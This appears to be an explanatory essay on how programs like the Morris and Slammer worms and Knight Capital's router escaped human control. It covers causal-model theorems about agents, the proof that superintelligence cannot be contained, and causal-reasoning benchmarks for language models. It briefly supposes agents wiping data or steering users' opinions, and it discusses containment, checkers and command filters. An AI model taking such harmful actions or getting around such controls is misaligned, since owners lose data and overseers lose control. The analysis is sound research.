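Suppose an alarm goes off when the worm has infected 1% of the vulnerable machines. According to this equation, the worm will have infected 90% of them 83 seconds later. The actual worm took longer, because after about three minutes its own traffic was overloading the networks it used. It still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

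Code Red, a 2001 worm, also searched at random, but its numbers doubled only every 37 minutes. By the same equation, engineers would have about six hours between 1% and 90% infection. The two worms used the same basic strategy and neither understood anything, but only Code Red spread slowly enough for people to act.

Many sites began blocking Slammer's packets within an hour, but Moore and colleagues concluded that this did nothing to limit the spread, since the worm had by then infected almost every machine it could. Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. The same researchers' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that it also disrupted data terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

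Slammer's author did not need to understand the program fully either. Two coding mistakes in its random-number generator confined each copy to a limited set of addresses. The copies started from different points, so together they could still reach the whole Internet.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

People can also lose control of programs that, unlike worms, are not built to spread. The broker Knight Capital lost control of a router, an ordinary business program that split each customer's order for shares into smaller orders and sent them to stock exchanges.

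The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in place. The code originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that responded to a signal formerly used to activate the old code, but a technician forgot to update one of the eight servers.

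On 1 August, orders carrying the signal reached that server and activated the old code, which could no longer detect when it had finished. In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

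Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in an account and could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the router. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

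That repair was an intervention, and it had the opposite of the effect the staff intended. They were in the position of Wiener's operator, who cannot use an off switch well without knowing what the machine is doing. They did not have enough causal understanding to fix the router, even though the router itself had none.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a trading program following its rule. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, focuses on one large seller of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the seller's program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

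Heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-frequency traders' computers were rapidly passing contracts back and forth among themselves. To use invented numbers, if such trading raises the volume from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 900 to 1,800 although nobody new wants to buy. The program was relying on an association between volume and demand that no longer held.

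The program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion, as prices fell, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down (MarketWatch, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

### How people stopped them

The Morris worm was gone from most sites within two days. According to the GAO, many sites disconnected their computers, which protected them but also delayed news of the remedy. Researchers at Berkeley published patches for the flaws the worm exploited. The worm had several ways in, so it reinfected machines at Purdue University that had a patch only for the mail program.

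Spafford and his colleagues at Purdue also confirmed a much simpler defence, which was to create a directory named "sh" in the folder where the worm assembled itself. The worm's commands deleted any file named "sh" and then gave the new copy that name. Morris had included an alternative name in case the file survived, but the commands did not check for a directory, so the worm failed in the same way each time it encountered one.

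Slammer was even easier to remove. IT World Canada quotes a specialist who recommended restarting the server and then patching it or closing the port, the numbered channel through which the worm entered. Knight's incident ended when the firm stopped the router from sending orders.

In the flash crash, the exchange's own software stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could go through. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling program went on selling into the rising market for more than five minutes. The pause was automatic and needed no more understanding than the selling program did. Moore and colleagues likewise argued that only automatic defences could deal with worms as fast as Slammer.

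The sceptic can argue better from how these cases ended than from the claim that such programs can't get out of control. None of the four programs could replace a method that had stopped working, so people who found out how a program worked could block it permanently, unless another person wrote a version that avoided the block.

This advantage has limits. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before Slammer appeared, but many owners had not installed it. Blocking Slammer caused little disruption because few important services used its port. Moore and colleagues noted that if it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, the block might have done more harm than the worm. A fixed method is also easy to defeat only after somebody has noticed it. Moore and colleagues also pointed out that a worm could stop searching once it had infected its targets and lie dormant. Identifying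 the attack could then take hours or days, and defenders might never find many of the infected machines.

### Whether anything escaped

A sceptic can answer that these were accidents and crimes for which people were responsible, and that no program escaped. If escaping requires an intention to get out, then by definition these programs did not escape, and neither would a worm that shut down every hospital in a country.

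If escaping means crossing a boundary or copying oneself elsewhere, both worms escaped, since they copied themselves onto machines whose owners had not agreed to it. Knight's router did not escape in this sense, because it stayed on Knight's servers and used a connection that Knight had given it. But for 45 minutes the staff could not stop or correct it, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. The program in the flash crash is a weaker example, because the price got out of control while the program's owner may still have been able to switch it off at any time.

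Morris was responsible for the worm, as the sceptic says, but neither he nor anyone else could stop it that night. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to gain unauthorised access, not that he meant to cause damage.

A sceptic could also reply that the worms did have goals. The Morris worm tried one way into a machine after another until one worked, and an observer could have predicted much of what it did by assuming that it sought new machines. It had a goal in the loose sense in which a bacterium has the goal of finding sugar. This reply is consistent with premise 3 but contradicts premise 2, because the worm then had a goal without any causal understanding. If the sceptic says instead that the goal was Morris's, the worm had no goal of its own and is again a counterexample to premise 3. This dispute doesn't arise for Knight's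 router, because it kept trading after it had filled its orders, and an observer could not have predicted that by assuming any sensible goal.

None of these programs caused a loss of control that was extremely costly or impossible to reverse. A sceptic could therefore weaken premise 3 and claim only that a system without goals cannot cause a lasting loss of control. The four cases are consistent with this claim, but people recovered because the programs could not adapt, which reflects a lack of ability more than a lack of goals. A program can adapt to some extent without understanding, by working through a list of methods or trying things at random. But it needs to predict the effects of its actions to work out why a method failed and which untried method would succeed.

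## Mathematical results on agents, causal models and containment

The worms failed as soon as people changed the worms' environment in a way their programmers had not foreseen. Researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, have since used the mathematics of causation to define agents by how they respond to such changes, and to prove what a system must know about the world to respond well. A separate result from the theory of computation concerns whether anyone can check in advance that a program is harmless.

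### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

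Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Then:

P(cheese | do(choose right)) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Choosing left gives 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, the values for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice will choose left in order to slide right. A mouse that switches in this way must have been choosing its direction based on where it would end up.

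Experiments can also distinguish the mouse's goal from what only helps it reach that goal. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that its position was only an instrumental goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments of this kind correctly identify a system's decisions and goals, under assumptions including that agents respond optimally to every change.

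If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a fixed script that copies a folder every night is not an agent by itself, because it would keep running even if someone redefined the copy command to erase the folder. The Morris worm was also a fixed script, and it was an agent only together with Morris, who did the adapting when he wrote the one-in-seven rule.

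AI agents are harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues write that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it can no longer change. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. However, a language-model agent with fixed weights can still respond to the results of its commands. An experimenter could change what a familiar command does, let the agent see the result or read a notice about the change, and check whether it chooses another command. The agent might pass this test for only some commands.

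The same test can reveal influence that nobody intended. Earlier researchers had proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from past users' clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, the data would differ, and so would the model and the recommendations. By this test, the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

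This definition only partly supports premise 2. A system that cannot adapt at all has no goals of its own in this sense. But the mouse may learn about the ice by slipping on it many times, and it would then count as an agent even though it could not predict the effect of any change it had not experienced.

### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no test with a score. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a goal U and a policy π:

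MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available to the system when it makes that decision, and |D| is the number of options. The comparison policies π′ model a system pursuing U with more or less success. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. The formula uses the π′ that best predicts the system's actual choices.

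If a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The model's average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from it also scores 0.69, because the measure detects only that the result is unlikely to be an accident.

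The score is zero if the system chooses at random or if nothing it does can affect the goal. The second condition depends on what the system can influence, not on what it knows. A thermostat that always turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score as highly as the perfect mouse, although Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. Premise 2 is false on this measure.

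The score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. The Slammer worm scores about zero if the decision is which address to attack next and the goal is infecting machines, because its random choices did not favour vulnerable machines. It gets the maximum score if the decision is whether to send a packet at all, because it always sent one. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may only mean that the investigator has overlooked the right variable. Conversely, any predictable system looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

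Reaching an easy goal is also weaker evidence that a system was aiming at it, because many policies would succeed. In an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four, and the score of the best policy for reaching it fell.

The score is also limited to behaviour under one set of conditions. The agent that always went to the coin's usual place would have scored well for seeking the coin until researchers moved it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from goals that only happen to fit the observed behaviour.

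### Robust agents need causal models

An agent can adapt to a change by trial and error, as a mouse does when it learns about ice by slipping several times. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what a system must know to act correctly after a change without retraining.

In their setting, an agent observes some facts about its surroundings and makes a decision. It receives a score, called its utility, which depends on both the decision and the surroundings. The decision does not change the surroundings, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. Somebody then intervenes on the surroundings and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the average score it loses compared with the best possible policy under the new conditions:

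δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

An agent satisfies a regret bound if its regret stays within a stated limit under every intervention in a given set. Richens and Everitt use a large set, which includes setting any variable in the environment to a chosen value, changing its value by a rule, and choosing at random among such changes.

The barometer example shows why such an agent needs causal knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it rains on 30% of days and that the barometer reads either "rain" or "dry" and is right 90% of the time. An agent scores 1 if it takes an umbrella on a wet day or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Following the barometer scores 0.9 on average, and no other policy does better.

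Now the needle sticks on "rain", and somebody tells the agent that it is stuck. If the agent keeps following the barometer, it takes the umbrella every day and scores 0.3. An agent that knows the needle does not cause rain leaves the umbrella at home and scores 0.7. The first agent's regret is therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Both agents may have learned from the same records, which fit either direction of causation, as in the storm example. It rained on 79% of the days when the barometer read "rain" (0.27 out of 0.34). If the needle caused the rain, a needle stuck on "rain" would bring rain on 79% of days, and taking the umbrella would be the right choice.

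Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent has zero regret under every intervention in their set, then anyone who knew all its choices could reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that affects its score, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions have finely balanced parameters, for example where a variable changes how widely the outcome varies but not its average.

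The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's choice switches. In the umbrella example, suppose that the needle is stuck and that a machine makes it rain with probability q, otherwise leaving the weather alone. The chance of rain is then q + 0.3(1 − q). The best policy is to start taking the umbrella when this passes one half, which happens when q is 2/7, or about 0.29. An investigator who does not know the ordinary chance of rain, r, can work it out from the switching point:

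q + r(1 − q) = 1/2, so r = (1/2 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.3

By repeating this with many mixtures of interventions, the investigator can recover the rest of the model.

The investigator's estimate of r is less precise if the agent makes small mistakes. Near the switching point, the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one, so an agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch at any q between 0.21 and 0.36. The estimate of r could then be anything from 0.22 to 0.36. If the agent's regret is at most 0.01, the estimate must lie between 0.29 and 0.31.

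Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a sufficiently accurate causal model is enough to choose well under these interventions. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. She cannot experiment with random decisions, so she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system would need similar knowledge to do as well as she does.

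An older theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is often cited as proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt note that it shows only that at least one optimal controller has a fixed, possibly trivial, response to each state. Their own theorem is much stronger and supports Pearl's view that a system needs a causal model to be reliable under distribution shift.

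In this theorem, an agent "has a causal model" if its choices contain the same information as a causal model. A table listing the right decision for every possible intervention would satisfy this definition, but it would not be a world model by Marcus's standard. Because the theorem is about what a system can do, it does not establish how the system stores what it knows.

The result also requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable that affects its score, including ones it cannot observe. No real system has to cope with all of them, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. Telling the agent about each change does not weaken the result, because coping with an unannounced change is at least as hard.

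A more serious restriction for AI agents is that the decision must not affect the environment, since an agent's commands change the computer it is working on. Richens and Everitt thought they could remove this restriction. Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) builds on their 2025 paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, where "mediation" means that decisions affect the score by changing the environment.

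In the 2026 paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan examine how an agent could use a causal model when nobody tells it what has changed. Their example is a delivery rover prepared for temperate cities and then sent somewhere with different friction or visibility. The rover's model represents friction and visibility separately. It assigns a probability to each combination of a present state and a possible change, and updates these probabilities after every action and observation. They prove that the extra uncertainty preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on.

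Even then, the agent may be unable to identify the change. If a fair coin starts landing heads three-quarters of the time, somebody may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The agent would see the same results either way.

### Long tasks need world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that act repeatedly and change their surroundings. As in Russell's model of the coffee robot, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). An approximate list of these probabilities is a world model in LeCun's sense.

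The agent receives goals such as reaching one state and then another. Two numbers describe its competence. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that it can handle. The failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent, so that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who knows such an agent's policy can estimate every probability in the environment, with an error of at most:

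√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the true probability P that an action works is 0.5, and an agent succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one. If it can do this for goals with 10 subgoals, its policy determines P to within 0.25. The error falls to 0.07 for 100 subgoals and 0.02 for 1,000. If an agent succeeds only 10% as often as the best possible one, but at goals with 1,000 subgoals, its policy still determines P to within 0.07. An agent that is unreliable at very long tasks must therefore have learned about as much as a reliable agent limited to shorter ones.

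The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. For example, a robot might push a door that sometimes sticks. An investigator asks it to choose, with its first action, whether the door will open at least k times in the next 100 pushes or fewer than k times, and it meets its goal if it chose correctly. A competent robot chooses the more likely result. If its choice changes as k rises past about 60, the door must open on about 60% of pushes. The agent has to be competent only at a small set of goals like this one, but the probabilities it must have learned would in principle be enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

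Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100, an agent that does 90% as well as the best possible one at goals with 100 subgoals determines the probability only to within 0.015. This margin of error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible. A competent agent could therefore not know about the kind of rare side effect that its operators would most want it to avoid.

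Short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the result of their next action, are exempt. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned anything about the probabilities, by constructing one whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are. Knight's router was similarly short-sighted. It sent each order without accounting for their total, and it needed no world model to cause damage.

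The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, which an agent working on a network of other people's computers cannot do. It also shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

Richens and colleagues add that pursuing new goals in a familiar environment takes less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose a pump and its warning light always switch on together. An agent can successfully make plans involving both without knowing which one triggers the other. It needs that knowledge only if somebody disconnects one of them.

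### What a missing causal model guarantees

The contrapositive of Richens and Everitt's theorem helps the sceptic, because it implies that a system without even an approximate causal model of what affects its score must do badly under at least one of the interventions in their set. The Morris worm had no such model, and researchers at Purdue found an intervention it could not handle, which was to create a directory named "sh".

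But the theorem guarantees only that such an intervention exists. The defenders still have to find it, and they may not be able to carry it out in time. The system may also do very well under the conditions it actually meets. For example, the agent that believes the needle causes rain scores 0.9 as long as the barometer works, the same as an agent with the right causal model. The mathematics does not show that a system without a causal model is harmless under the conditions where it succeeds.

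A system that fails at its task can still do harm. Regret measures what the system loses by its own score, and other people may lose much more. Knight's router failed badly at filling its customers' orders, and that failure nearly ruined the firm. If a coding agent misjudges the effect of a command and wipes a hard drive, its regret is high, but the drive's owner has still lost the data.

The theorems do not prove that today's AI agents have causal models either. They apply to any system that meets their conditions, and only tests can show how closely a particular language model does. But they do imply that a system that copes with nearly any change to its environment must have a causal model of that environment, in the sense used by Richens and Everitt. Any reassurance from premise 1 therefore depends on AI systems remaining unreliable in new conditions, which their developers are trying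 to change.

### Whether anyone can check that a program is harmless

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure can always tell in advance whether a program would do harm. Such a procedure would let people refuse to run harmful programs. Their paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human, but the core of their proof applies to programs of any kind.

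The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly in every case. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program that checks whether it will stop and then does the opposite, so the procedure would be wrong about that program.

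Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always decide correctly whether a program R with input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if and only if T stops.
4. By applying the checker to the new program, we could therefore find out whether T stops, whatever T and I are.
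5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

T could be a very simple program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently prove whether the new program would ever do its harm. The program understands nothing about people or primes, and we don't need to attribute any goal to it, so the argument does not assume either of the things that the sceptic says AI systems lack.

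To apply the result to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program and could take at least one action that harms people. They conclude that no procedure can allow every harmless action and block every harmful one, and that the best we can hope for is a small but nonzero error rate.

However, the proof rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Many particular programs are easy to check. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints a single word and stops can see that it is harmless in ordinary circumstances. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove important properties of restricted kinds of program, as they have in train scheduling. But they deny that this would help with superintelligence, because a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of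 the whole world.

That is a good reason to expect that checking a superintelligence would be very difficult, but it does not follow from the halting problem. A program written in a general-purpose language may still be simple enough to check. Developers could also use a checker that approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe. Such a checker could avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. It might reject all of today's large neural networks, but their developers could still check the simpler software around them, such as a filter that controls which commands an agent may run.

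People can also contain a program without predicting what it would do. A computer with no connection to anything else cannot attack a stranger's server, whatever its program would do. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this option, but object that complete isolation would mean giving up the system's benefits. Their theorem is about containment that still allows useful actions, which is what developers want when they connect an agent to the Internet.

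A limit on running time removes the halting problem but not the practical problem of predicting harm. If the scaffolding ends an agent's task after 1,000 steps, the task is certain to stop, but the agent could do harm at step 10. To rule that out, the checker would need a causal model to predict how each step will affect the world outside the computer, even if the program has none. A programmer who read Slammer's 376 bytes could have worked out that it would send packets to random addresses as fast as it could. To foresee the cancelled flights, the programmer would also have had to know which airlines depended on the networks those packets would overload.

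## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that current AI systems lack causal understanding, is a claim about particular models, so researchers can test it. The main difficulty is that a model may give the right answer to a causal question without working it out.

### Causal facts as patterns in text

A language model will confirm that it gets colder as one climbs a mountain. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that such answers are no evidence of causal understanding. A scientist could discover the effect of altitude on temperature from measurements, but a language model can pick it up from a sentence in Wikipedia. They argue that the model learns from such text only a correlation between the words of the question and those of the right answer.

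Like Pearl, Zečević and colleagues recognise that text offers a way round the limits of passive data, because people have already written down what causes what. Their example is the strong correlation (0.79) between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates. National wealth is a plausible cause of both. Somebody who reads that wealth explains the correlation and that chocolate has no effect on prizes can conclude:

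P(many laureates | do(more chocolate)) = P(many laureates)

A person can answer a question about an intervention by reading a sentence that states the answer. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only in this way. In their view, a model succeeds when the causal fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. If they are right, training on more text would give a model more causal facts to repeat, along with more falsehoods, but would never enable it to work out a new fact.

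Zečević and colleagues' own tests only partly support their conjecture. They asked 20 questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly at first, and all of them after seeing worked examples. Two other models also improved, but largely because the examples led them to answer "yes" every time, which was right for 75% of the questions. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about imaginary things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. It may have seen some of the other questions in training, as the researchers suspected, but it is unlikely to have read any facts about Quab. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 learned this form of inference from text, and it probably did, but applying a rule to a new case is more than repeating a fact.

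### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) answered an earlier version of the parrot argument in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a system could learn to do science by reading about experiments, and then run new experiments of its own.

In the simplest test by Lampinen and colleagues, five variables, A to E, affected one another in a different way each time. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. During training, an agent learned to imitate records of the expert and took no actions itself. These records included no case in which D affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the agent experiment on systems in which changing D was the best way to raise E. The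 agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had produced the highest value so far.

The agent had thus learned a procedure from passive data and used it to discover a causal link that was absent from its training. This does not contradict Pearl's mathematics, because the data included somebody's interventions and their results. Scientific papers and accounts of debugging also include interventions and results.

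Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples covering only two of the three properties. Chinchilla could solve problems involving the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

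These were small systems without feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues do not claim that passive training is as good as learning by acting. Their result shows that passive training does not rule out causal ability, but it doesn't show how much of that ability any other model has. Zečević and colleagues could still call the agent a parrot that repeats the experimental method, but that distinction would matter little for control as long as the method works.

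### Questions without familiar facts

Tests can keep models from reciting memorized causal facts by using variables with no real-world meaning. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 such questions. Each question lists correlations between variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, if A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved, then C must be an effect of both.

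CLadder, also from 2023, is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, sometimes with nonsense words. A question of this type, with invented numbers, might read:

> Zup affects blick and glom, and blick affects glom. Without zup, glom occurs in 20% of cases without blick and 10% of cases with it. With zup, glom occurs in 80% of cases without blick and 70% of cases with it. Half of all cases have zup. Blick occurs in 10% of cases without zup and 90% of cases with it. Would bringing about blick make glom more likely?

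In the records, glom occurs in 64% of cases with blick and only 26% of cases without it, so the correlation suggests "yes". But this is because blick usually comes with zup. If we set blick ourselves, zup stays at 50%:

P(glom | do(blick)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4

P(glom | do(no blick)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

The answer is therefore "no".

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) reports that the models of 2023 were close to random on Corr2Cause, and that models given extra training on it failed when the variables were renamed or the questions reworded. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) improved the results of five models by breaking the task into the steps of a standard algorithm and asking for one step at a time. The improvement, which held when the variables were renamed, suggests that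 these models could do much of the reasoning if they were given the plan.

Scores on CLadder have risen from slightly above chance to over 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tested old and new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% when it could reason before answering and 81.4% when it could not. It did about as well on the original questions with nonsense words (94.1%) and on those whose causal relations defy common sense (95.2%). Reciting familiar facts cannot explain these scores, which also count against Pearl's prediction that a model would have to start from scratch when the same causal structure came with new content.

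However, Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability was larger than the second. It scored 87%. In the question about zup, for example, anyone who compares only the first two probabilities about glom, 20% and 10%, will get the right answer.

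Clarke and colleagues also removed the description of what affects what, without which the questions have no definite answer. The scores of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the probabilities needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one case, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reliably turned GPT-5.2's right answer into a wrong one. Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training and learned patterns in how the questions are generated.

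They then tried CounterBench, a similar test by other researchers. The table gives some of the results. The middle column covers a type of CLadder question whose answer depends only on whether it asks if one thing affects another or if it does not.

| System | All CLadder questions | Collider-bias questions | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 50.3% |
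| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 100% | 79.1% |

The CounterBench scores are a strong reason not to treat success on CLadder as proof of a general skill. But they are hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 and far more capable models all score about 50%, which might reflect a quirk of the test or the prompt. The collider-bias scores count against Clarke and colleagues' preferred explanation. These questions have the easiest shortcut in CLadder, and the random forest found it every time. A model that had learned the generator's habits should do very well on them, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% wrong. The models are probably doing some reasoning and some guessing from surface clues, but we can't work out the proportions from CLadder.

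### Choosing which experiment to run

In practice, an agent rarely receives a list of the relevant variables and probabilities. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether agents can decide for themselves what to find out. In the main test, output has fallen in a simulated system such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The agent may run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before it recommends a repair. Chen and colleagues assigned each control's effect at random so that an agent could not rely on knowing how greenhouses work. They also added traps, such as a control that improves the reported output but not the actual output.

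To pass, an agent must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and get the causes mostly right. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights each passed in less than 4%.

Choosing experiments seems to be a different skill from answering causal questions. In a second test, Chen and colleagues told agents which effect to investigate. With one type of scaffolding, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 96% of the basic questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 62%, although GPT-6 Astra had done better on repairs. *DiG-bench* (2026), which uses games with hidden rules, also separates discovering a rule from using it. Once Gemini 3.1 Pro had the rules, there was only one game it still couldn't beat.

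Chen and colleagues examined why repairs failed. In its first run, Astra separately tested a control that mattered in 94% of cases, but it tried a working repair in only half. Its failed attempts usually lacked a second control or the right dose. When the fall in output had two independent causes, no model repaired more than 6% of the systems. Memory was part of the problem, because agents could carry information forward only in their own notes or by analysing stored data. When Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

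A successful repair does not require much understanding either. A fixed script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output, then tested them in turn, repaired about 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra. But the script was poor at identifying causes, and like Astra, it failed when there were two independent causes.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, including moving and clicking. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and made each game different from the others and from existing video games. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it.

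The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a strong human player completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a, the system's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

A system that takes ten times as many actions as the person would score 1%. This penalises trying every option, and a random player should solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

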